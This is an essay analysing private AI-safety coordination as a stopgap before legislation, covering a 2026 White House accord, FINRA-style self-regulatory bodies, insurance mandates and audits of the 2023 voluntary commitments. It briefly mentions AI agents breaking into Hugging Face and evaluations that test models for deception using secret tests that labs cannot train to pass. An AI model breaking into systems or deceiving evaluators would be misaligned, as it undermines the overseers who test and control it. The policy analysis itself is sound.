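Critics got their best example of a temporary arrangement replacing law on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made self-regulation Washington's formal response to the recent safety failures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", but Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared beside the executives and pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's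 *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

The Senate's delay began before the accord, though, so the accord cannot have caused it. That same morning, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. The accord could matter as an excuse for inaction only if senators would otherwise have acted, and their talks had already stalled without it.

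Supporters can reply that companies which coordinate in public also have to explain why, and that their explanations put pressure on Congress. Carson (2026), who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that the executives' warnings make it harder to claim that regulation can wait. Three days after Amodei's September essay, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. On this evidence D could even be negative, although experiments on whether voluntary rules weaken the demand for law are a better guide than one month of events in Washington.

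A short postponement can also cause a long legislative delay. With the example numbers, coordination stops being worthwhile once it delays the law by about six months. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. If coordination gives reluctant leaders an excuse to wait past that date, it could delay the law by much more than six months.

### Staff, members and defenders

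If governments do pass a law but it is weak, how long it stays weak depends on who defends the old arrangement. By then the private body will have a presence in Washington, and critics expect its employees and paying members to argue for keeping the arrangement.

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) argues that waiting can make a technology harder to regulate. He describes a race between policymakers learning how to regulate it and an industry turning its growth into political power. Policymakers learn about most harms only as people use the technology, so they cannot learn much without letting the industry grow. By the time they know which rule they want, the industry may be strong enough to block it. His cautionary example is cryptocurrency, whose companies became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections.

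He adds that an interest group has to be organised to be powerful. The best outcome he can imagine is an industry whose companies compete in politics as well as in the market, so that their lobbying reveals to lawmakers what they privately know about the technology. Coordination on safety makes this less likely, because it gets rivals used to agreeing on a position before they talk to the government.

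A City Journal article already recommends self-regulation on its merits, as the path most likely to lead to sensible measures, without calling it a stopgap. The labs' histories are not reassuring either. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recall that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded both companies, and argue that market incentives then turned both into the kind of corporation their founders had feared.

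The obvious reply is that private promises look too fragile to become entrenched. Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop lasted less than three years. Critics who say that such promises restrain nobody also seem to have weak grounds for arguing that they will become permanent.

But some parts of an arrangement last longer than others. Anthropic dropped the promise that could have been most burdensome and kept publishing its framework, which is easy to do. A private body could likewise keep its meetings, staff and reputation after its members had abandoned the hard commitments. The public would then have the worst combination, a low r and a high H.

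A long H alone does limited damage. In the worked example, if the chance of a weaker law (q) is 10%, the weakness would have to last 110 months, or just over nine years, before coordination did more harm than good. If q is 20%, 55 months would be enough. Supporters can answer part of the objection with a sunset clause that names a date. The 2023 White House commitments were instead to run until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the companies themselves can influence when that happens.

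### Who defines "dangerous"

Critics expect that if companies first decide among themselves which models are dangerous and how much testing is enough, lawmakers will start from the companies' answers. That would raise both q and e, the share of the risk that a weaker law fails to remove. In the example, coordination stops being worthwhile once q reaches about 18%, so even a modest effect would be enough for this objection to succeed.

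Callander argues that the companies that enter a market first also enter politics first, and can lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach. Later companies then have a motive to copy that approach, so that nobody can turn the standards against them, and other approaches go untried. Industries often get stuck with an early method because they have learned to use it well, and that skill is some compensation, but Callander sees none when the cause is lobbying.

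The 2023 commitments and the June 2026 executive order focus on checks before release, which might have missed the Hugging Face break-in. Carson argues that the most dangerous models are the ones companies are still training and testing, and he wants binding standards for high-risk internal evaluations. A law that only copied the companies' older practices would put its checks at the wrong stage of development.

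Some lawmakers went beyond copying industry practice. New York and Illinois will require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and Illinois added independent auditors. This is the supporters' best evidence that a private baseline can be a first draft of law. They can also cite Callander's own premise that nobody yet knows the right rules, since a legislature that ignored industry practice would be guessing.

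One remedy is to make the definitions easy to change. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend regulatory definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. A poor definition inherited from industry would then do less lasting harm, though companies would always have a reason to lobby the officials.

### Companies deciding for the public

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) answered Amodei's September essay five days after it appeared. Dave Karpf, who writes about the politics and history of the internet, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says. But he objects that Anthropic, Amodei's company, profits from the outcome, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public. Karpf thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic,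 which can revise them whenever they get in its way.

Karpf is most critical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that they matter because they are backed by fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since he has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if the company or its funders match such salaries, the evaluators will depend on the people they are judging, and if nobody does, they will be outmatched or will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei names, has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke.

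Karpf draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The comparison only partly supports his argument, because federal law already required companies like Enron to have their accounts audited, and the audit failed anyway. The lesson is about who chooses and pays the auditor, and it applies equally to the audits that Illinois will require by law. Karpf is more convincing when he argues that an evaluator has less power if the company can dismiss it.

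Karpf's essay makes two separate objections. The first is that self-interest will make the restraint weak, which lowers r, and evidence could settle whether this is true. The second is that private companies have no right to set the level of danger for everybody else. This objection applies whatever the value of r, because even a benevolent cartel that judged every risk correctly would be deciding without asking anyone else. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want rules that include civil society and the people AI affects. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, similarly stresses that the labs' decisions should serve the public interest.

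Supporters have a good answer to the objection that companies have no right to make this decision. A lab that goes ahead at full speed also sets the level of danger for everyone else without asking them. Until there is a law, companies will make this choice either way, so their lack of standing is a reason to pass the law, not a reason to prefer racing. Amodei argues that society must have a say and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation. Still, if companies have no mandate, they should at least publish their thresholds and reasons when they coordinate, and avoid settling questions that could wait for a legislature.

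The evidence on motive is mixed. Thirteen days after Karpf's essay, Basu reported that Altman would delay OpenAI's own share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Karpf had said Amodei would not make that sacrifice. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

### Unable or unwilling

In the stopgap argument, T, the number of months until a law would otherwise come, depends only on governments. The phrase "until governments can act" suggests that they are trying to act but cannot yet. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Treebeard is slow by nature, so the comparison leaves out the possibility that governments are slow partly because others pay to delay them.

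A government is unable to regulate if it lacks tests, staff or access to models, and unwilling if it could get these things, or pass a law without them, but chooses not to. In 2026 the United States was both. It had no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of a model. But the June executive order also ruled out mandatory licensing as a matter of policy, and in September a Senate bill was waiting for leaders to schedule a vote. An article in Lawfare reports that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows, so public opposition was not the obstacle.

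Governments' inability to regulate also results partly from their past unwillingness to prepare. Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory capacity takes a long time to build, but that governments can start now, at negligible cost to AI companies, by gathering information, protecting whistleblowers and learning to test models. A government that declines to do this today really will be unable to regulate in two years.

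The distinction matters because companies can affect a government's willingness to regulate much more easily than its skill at regulating. The stopgap argument uses the gap before the law to justify private coordination. If that gap exists because politicians are unwilling to act, companies can help prolong it by lobbying against strict bills and by making promises that calm the public. The objection is that companies cannot justify their conduct by a condition they help to maintain.

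A piece from the policy institute CEPA comes close to making the circular argument openly. It was written during the debate over California's SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. The bill originally proposed a state division that could create and enforce standards for AI developers. Industry opposed the bill, and legislators changed it dramatically. The piece predicts that Republican opposition and industry lobbying would block anything similar in Congress, and concludes that self-regulation could be "politically palatable". This forecast may be right, but using it to justify the industry's own arrangement would mean that companies can earn the right to replace a law by lobbying hard enough against it.

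The break-even condition takes T as given, so it ignores any delay the companies cause. Using the invented numbers from the break-even example, suppose a good law could arrive in 12 months, but the companies' lobbying delays it to 24, and the companies coordinate throughout. They remove 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 units of risk. If they had neither lobbied nor coordinated, the law would have removed 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 units in the second year alone. The public is 3.6 units worse off, but the condition still counts the full 4.8 units as a benefit of coordination.

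The temporary arrangement may also become permanent if the government is unwilling to act, rather than unable. Outsiders can observe an unable government becoming able through steps such as hiring staff and building tests, but an unwilling one may never take over.

This argument depends on whether the companies prolong the gap before governments act, and Anthropic's record counts against that charge. In June 2026 Amodei asked that the government be able to "block or deter deployment" of models it finds too risky, as even the hostile *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* in The New Republic reports. In September he called on governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators, and in November he presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the law he wanted. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes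 that his proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". A company that was content with the gap would be unlikely to put this much effort into closing it.

Critics have two answers. West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observed that OpenAI always qualified its requests for regulation, for example by limiting it to models above some threshold, which exempted everything the company was already selling. This is a serious point about everyday harms, but it is weaker here because the stopgap argument concerns only the most capable models. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes the more damaging criticism. Amodei had warned in an essay of grave danger soon, but proposed transparency rules first and binding ones later. California took almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass a light transparency law, so a company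 that expected danger within a year or two should have asked for stronger rules sooner. His requests since June have been much stronger.

On this record, the simplest version of the charge does not apply to Anthropic, at least for 2026. But six companies signed the September accord, so one company's record cannot clear the industry, and the objection fully applies to any company that signs a private pact while opposing or ignoring every binding bill.

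The objection is weaker than it seems, even against a company that helped cause the gap. People are in danger during the gap regardless of who caused it, so the company should still help protect them, and has more reason to than a company that played no part. But it loses the right to use the gap as an excuse for keeping the law out. A fair condition would be that any company making the stopgap argument publicly supports a specific bill that would bind it, and does not pay others to oppose that bill.

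### Smaller firms, open models and users

Critics on the other side fear that coordination will restrain too much, and restrain the wrong people. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to established drug companies designing the approval process for generic drugs and making it so expensive that none reach the market. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks was already making this charge of regulatory capture in August.

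Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the most to lose. A rule that a developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would sound neutral but exclude them entirely. The Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* accuses Amodei of wanting to send such models to "software jail". But published weights are also the clearest case of a release nobody can undo, so a rule written for safety and one written out of self-interest might have the same wording.

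Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate the supply of the models on which smaller companies build their products, and also compete with those companies. If the three agreed to give only trusted partners access to a model, they would be choosing which of their rivals got it. Ordinary users would wait longest for access. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* describes the result as a market in which a few favoured insiders have the best models and everybody else is locked out.

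Amodei's September essay says coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase that helps these critics. He seems to mean that no leader would lose ground to another, but a small company could reasonably read it as a promise that the leaders would stay ahead of everyone else.

Supporters can reply that a limit on the frontier binds only the companies at the frontier, so smaller firms can catch up while the leaders slow down. The state acts similarly place their heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic restricted Mythos by itself, and the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so the restricted releases of 2026 did not come from an agreement among rivals. The reply works for limits on training, but it is weak for rules about who may have a finished model, because the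 leaders keep using what others cannot get.

The break-even condition leaves out this harm. With the example numbers and q at 10%, coordination has a net benefit of 1.5 units over the 27 months it lasts, or about 0.06 units a month. If the monthly harm to users and smaller firms were equivalent to more than about 6% of a month's catastrophic risk, it would outweigh that benefit. Whether the harm seems too great or negligible therefore depends on how large someone thinks the risk is, which may be why people who disagree about the risk don't address each other's arguments.

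### The months with neither law nor agreement

A critic who rejects coordination still has to say what should happen before a law takes effect. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, writes that if Amodei believes AI should advance more slowly, he should slow down his own company while lawmakers turn whatever works into law. This would not require a cartel or permission. But Barrett thinks a broad wave of self-regulation is unlikely, and the record suggests that a company acting alone will make only small sacrifices.

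Karpf would rely on existing law. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter summary of his essay, argues that companies facing strict liability for products that hack websites would soon slow down on their own. California's suit against OpenAI will test this. Liability is suited to harms that a company can pay for, perhaps even a very expensive cyberattack, but it does little about a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it and courts might not be functioning.

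Others want Congress to act at once. Carson asks for mandatory incident reports and guaranteed access for auditors. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI. But even a law that passes quickly leaves a gap before it takes effect. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act nine months before its effective date.

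So for some months a critic must choose between private coordination and none. A critic who thinks that r is close to zero can say that the public gives up nothing by refusing, but must then show that private agreements restrain nobody. A critic who accepts the example's figures has the harder task of arguing that it is worth leaving a fifth of the risk in place for two years to avoid a weaker law for the five years after that.

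## The conditional view: private rules under public supervision

Some people would accept private coordination on the conditions that a public body supervises it and that the agreement specifies from the start how it will end. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues for something like the first condition, saying that a private rule-making body could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has come close to the second. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Bengio understands the pragmatic case for voluntary rules but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones.

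Others set stricter terms. On 16 September 2026, ARI, the advocacy group that Carson runs, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). A private body could still do some of the work under such a law but could not decide what counts as safe.

### How Wall Street polices itself

The usual model is the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. American securities markets have used it since the 1930s. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but left stock exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves. According to the Cato Institute, William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said that government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind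 the door" and hope never to use it. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended the model to brokers who trade directly with each other rather than on an exchange. In 2007 these brokers' association merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA is a private nonprofit company, but a brokerage firm has to belong to it in order to trade securities. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains how it divides the work with the SEC:

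- FINRA writes the rules, on matters such as customer protection, record-keeping and fraud.
- The SEC approves them. A major change goes out for public comment first and often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it.
- FINRA inspects its members, investigates suspected violations and imposes fines, suspensions or permanent bans.
- A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

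Industry fees pay for all this. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion is almost as large as the SEC's. To limit the industry's influence, the SEC requires a majority of independent directors, and FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

The government's share of the power grew in 1975, when Congress responded to gaps in the exchanges' self-policing by giving the SEC more authority to review the private bodies' decisions, change their rules and enforce the law directly. Private rules therefore did not keep the government out of securities markets permanently, but the change came 41 years after the 1934 Act, and private bodies still do most of the daily work. The securities model meets the first condition but has never met the second.

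### A FINRA for AI

Thomas, a Harvard law student at the time, proposed an AI version in April 2026. He would build on the Frontier Model Forum, adding the legal authority, compulsory membership and government supervisor it lacks. Google took up the idea in June, and Hassabis published his own version on 14 July. Within days Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body under the SEC, which the White House was reviewing. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), it was unclear what tests the plan would require or who would pay. On 3 September the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described the administration as considering it.

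Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would have labs voluntarily share their models with a new body for up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for cyber and biological dangers and for signs of deception, and would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. In time it would build its own secret tests, so that labs could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body running before the end of the year, with a mostly independent board.

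This is the kind of roadmap Bengio wants, but it has no dates. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were robust enough, and a lab that preferred the voluntary phase could keep finding fault with them for years.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a gentler start. Its "frontier AI regulatory organization" would first oversee annual audits of whether each lab follows its own published framework, and later move on to common safety standards. A company could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report, which would then go to the organisation in confidence. Illinois will require developers to publish their audit reports, so Google's proposal is weaker on this point than an existing law.

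*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) supplies much of the detail that the companies left out. The supervising agency could order the SRO to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the proposal was inadequate. Examiners would review a model's whole life cycle, starting with the choice of training data. Models for internal use would also have to pass safety tests, a requirement that would probably have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A lab could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the agency, then to a federal court.

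Two of Thomas's suggestions should worry anyone who fears capture. A candidate for an independent seat on the board would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, so the companies could block people meant to oversee them. Thomas also wants to begin before Congress acts, through a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. He offers early members an advantage in setting norms "likely to persist through formal recognition", which is what critics of the stopgap argument object to.

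Not every lab wants a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's preference for a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would instead strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

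### Insurers and licensed evaluators

Two other designs rely on private enforcers. Under an insurance mandate, a lab must buy cover against catastrophe, and the insurer polices the lab because it would have to pay for any damage. Under regulatory markets, the government licenses several private evaluators, which compete to test the labs' models.

| | Self-regulatory organisation | Insurance mandate | Regulatory markets |
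|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The industry body | The insurer, in its contract | The government sets the outcome; evaluators choose the tests |
| Who approves them | A federal agency | Nobody, beyond the legal minimum of cover | The licensing agency |
| Who disciplines a lab | The industry body, with the agency behind it | The insurer, through its prices or by refusing cover | The evaluator, by withholding approval |
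| Where a lab can appeal | The body's board, the agency, then a court | A court, over the contract | Another evaluator, or a court |
| Who pays | The industry, through fees or a levy | The lab, through premiums | The lab, as a customer |

The case for insurance starts from the fact that some companies could cause more damage than they could pay for. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the lab can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the law required it to buy $500 billion of cover at a fair price, it would pay $5 billion a year, and it could reduce that bill by making an accident less likely.

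Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. An insurer can monitor labs, charge riskier ones more, leave part of the loss with the lab, require certain precautions and refuse claims that arise from gross negligence. It can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter regulation.

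Trout proposes that a single specialised insurer cover a few major developers, for catastrophes only. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so that each lab would help pay for the others' disasters and have a reason to want them inspected. He would not let a lab meet the insurance mandate through an insurer it alone owns, since the lab would then be policing itself. The weakness is that if the only insurer refused to cover a lab, a private company would in effect have banned it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he says it did not fund the research.

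The size of the policies is a more basic problem. Thomas points out that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and that the government provides another layer above that. A policy of that size would cover half of the $1 billion in damage at which New York and Illinois begin to count an event as catastrophic, and 0.5% of a $100 billion loss. Cyber insurers also failed for decades to make their customers safer. They finally succeeded largely by requiring old precautions such as multi-factor login and prompt software updates. Insurance seems good at spreading precautions that already work, but frontier labs do not yet know which precautions would contain their most dangerous models.

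Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, add that insurers cannot price AI risk until the government makes clear who is liable for what. They favour regulatory markets, in which the government would decide which outcomes matter, such as a limit on biological risk, and would license evaluators that could show their methods were credible and independent. The evaluators, not the labs, would design and run the tests. An evaluator would lose its licence if it misled the government, lost its independence or let its methods go out of date.

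This design could start with voluntary approval. Under a bill in Ohio, a court would presume that a lab had taken reasonable care if it had submitted to a licensed evaluator, although the other side could try to prove otherwise. Insurers could charge such labs less, and governments could refuse to buy from the rest. (Amodei's June proposal also allows for government-authorised private evaluators.) But none of these incentives would stop a lab determined to release a model.

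The danger is that labs will choose the most lenient evaluator. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the securities issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A licensing agency could catch a lenient evaluator, but Thomas argues that it would have to develop and run its own tests to do so, duplicating the evaluator's work.

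### Who supervises, and who pays

Thomas's criticism also applies to his own design. An agency that cannot test a model cannot easily tell whether an SRO's rules are any good. So the conditional view requires governments to have some of the capacity whose absence is supposed to justify a stopgap.

Each candidate for supervisor has weaknesses. Thomas concedes that the SEC, the supervisor in the Bessent plan, has neither the technical expertise nor the security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. CAISI has the expertise, but its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had worked for Anthropic. Thomas adds that the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will be under political control.

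Supporters can point out that a supervisor needs fewer people than a full regulator, since it reviews rules that others have drafted. But those reviewers still have to be very good, and they need access to the models. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. They propose multi-year contracts that tie a lab's funding for the evaluators to access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that the lab could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

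FINRA's record shows what can happen when an industry pays its own regulator. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, thinks some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it is not neutral. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police those dealers. The SEC responded by requiring more public members on the predecessor's board.

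An AI body might have a dozen members, while FINRA has more than 3,000, so each member would have far more influence, although outsiders could also watch each one more closely. Thomas would fund the body through a levy on computing power, shared by every buyer, to weaken any single lab's hold over the budget. Nguyen and colleagues would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for the people who define "safe". Theirs is the better rule, because a biased definition would do the most lasting damage, but they don't say where the money for that work would come from instead.

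### What the courts allow

American courts let private bodies help regulate only if public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. concluded in November 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary and covered only expulsion, which in practice puts a broker out of business. Blocking a frontier model could cost a lab far more than expulsion costs a broker.

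Congress can fix some defects of this kind. In November 2022, another appeals court struck down the rule-making powers of a private horseracing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within six weeks, though lawsuits over the authority's enforcement powers continued.

*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) raises an objection that would be harder to repair, which is that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its officials enforce federal law without being appointed in the way the Constitution requires. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC* in summer 2026. If the courts agreed, they would be going much further than the *Alpine* ruling did, and an AI body on the same pattern could not enforce binding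 rules either.

Even if FINRA survives, the Cato Institute argues, closer supervision makes a private body more likely to be lawful but also brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Cato would therefore have several specialised private bodies develop tests and carry out audits, each under an agency that already knows the field. Only the government could punish a lab or permanently block a model. Ordinary agencies have legal troubles too, as *Governing AI Without Agencies* points out, because courts no longer have to defer to their readings of the law.

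These cases matter less for a stopgap than for whatever follows it. A voluntary agreement that any lab can leave raises few of these constitutional questions, but they become serious once the law requires labs to join or obey. That is a good reason to give any coercive powers to an agency rather than to the private body.

### A model interim agreement

None of the SRO proposals from Hassabis, Google and Thomas sets an end date for the voluntary phase. Mehta (2026) comes closer in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposing a voluntary reporting scheme that he intends to become law. Labs would declare warning signs in advance, and the controls on a model would tighten if those signs appeared.

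Suppose that several labs agree, from 1 January 2027, to let a joint team test each new frontier model for 30 days, and to hold the model back if the members vote that it is too dangerous. (Competition law may forbid part of this.) An agreement that met both conditions might include these invented terms:

1. The agreement ends on 31 December 2028. If the president has by then signed a federal law on the same risks that is not yet in force, the agreement continues until the law takes effect, for at most nine months.
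2. The members hand over their tests and records to a federal agency within 30 days if a law gives the agency power to require tests, or if the agency certifies that it can run them.
3. The members publish every decision to clear or hold back a model within 14 days, with their reasons and any dissent.
4. A CAISI official attends every meeting, sees every document and may publish objections.
5. Any developer of a frontier model may join on equal terms, with fees in proportion to revenue. Decisions need a two-thirds majority.
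6. No member may cite the agreement, directly or through a trade group, as a reason to reject or delay legislation.

Such terms could be worth having even if they worked only half the time. In the earlier break-even example, with a 30% chance of a weaker law, coordination added a net 2.1 units of risk. If the terms cut that chance to 15%, the expected loss from a weaker law would fall from 5.4 units to 2.7, and coordination would reduce risk by a net 0.6 units.

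The end date addresses the fear that the arrangement will become permanent. To keep it going, its staff and members would have to argue for a new agreement, which is harder than defending an old one. The nine-month extension is included because three months with neither agreement nor law would lose 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units, the entire gain. The end date fails if the members simply sign the same text again under another name. It also gives each lab a reason to cheat in the last few months, when the others have little time left to retaliate.

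The handover events are meant to stop companies from deciding when the government is ready. Anyone can check whether a law is in force or an agency has signed a certificate, whereas lawyers could dispute for years whether a law had met the vague ending condition of the 2023 White House commitments. But an unwilling government may never sign a certificate, which leaves only the end date. The agency may also receive the tests without any power to use them. Mehta admits that the two agencies in his scheme, CAISI and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, have no mandate to demand or enforce reports of AI incidents.

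Publishing decisions addresses the complaint that companies are choosing the level of danger for everybody else. Outsiders could criticize a poor definition of "dangerous" before a legislature copied it. The labs might still decide on a private call beforehand and publish a bland summary. Some secrecy is also justified, because announcing that a model is unusually good at designing pathogens reveals that such a model is possible. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details for officials with clearance. The observer could check that members were not using the confidential levels to hide embarrassments.

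The observer would also make it harder for the members to divide the market among themselves, and would learn how frontier testing is done, which the government needs to know before it can take over. The risk is that a lone official among better-paid experts will stay quiet, and the companies could then point out that a government observer never objected.

Open membership is meant to reassure smaller firms that fear being shut out by incumbents, but it would do little for them if the tests excluded open-weight models. Adding members also makes a veto more dangerous, because one mistaken lab could block a safe model. A two-thirds vote avoids this, but it lets the large labs outvote the small ones if there are enough large labs.

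The promise not to cite the agreement as a reason to delay legislation is probably the hardest term to enforce. Every member might gain if the others broke it, so none would be eager to sue. A government that sued a company over its lobbying would run into constitutional protections for free speech. The members could instead give an outside charity the right to collect a set penalty for each breach, say 1% of annual revenue. A company could still oppose a bill on other grounds, such as competition with China, unless the agreement also required it to name a binding bill it supports. Senators who would rather not vote can also cite the agreement themselves, since the promise binds only the companies.

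## Whether private coordination restrains dangerous conduct

An agreement is worthless if the labs would have behaved the same way without it, even if it has an end date, an official present and open membership. In the break-even condition, r is the share of the risk that coordination removes. With the example numbers and a 10% chance of a weaker law, coordination is worthwhile only if r is above about 0.14.

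Nobody has measured how much private coordination restrains dangerous conduct in frontier AI. The evidence so far is a scorecard on the 2023 promises, a few weeks in which outsiders worked inside two labs, and a secret about encryption that the labs kept for months. The nuclear and chemical industries have much longer records of private coordination.

### How companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws and whether it has a programme for detecting insiders who might steal model weights. Two researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, using only what the companies had published by the end of that year.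 They gave the same answer in 76% of cases and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. (One passage of the paper gives an average of 22.9%, but that is inconsistent with the scores it reports for individual companies.) The average for encouraging outsiders to report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, overstates how well companies did, because half of them made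 no models of that kind and most of those passed by default.

Weak security for model weights is a serious problem because nobody can recall stolen weights. But the study scores companies on what they disclose, so a lab with excellent security gets a zero if it doesn't disclose its measures, and it may have good reasons not to.

A worse problem for estimating r is that the scores have no baseline. OpenAI gets a point for hiring outside experts to attack its models, but it had already done so with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it made that promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign scored well because the commitments already suited their existing practices, and they want future signatories to report what they changed as a result of signing. The commitments also required no delays, so a company could earn a perfect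 score without restraining itself at all.

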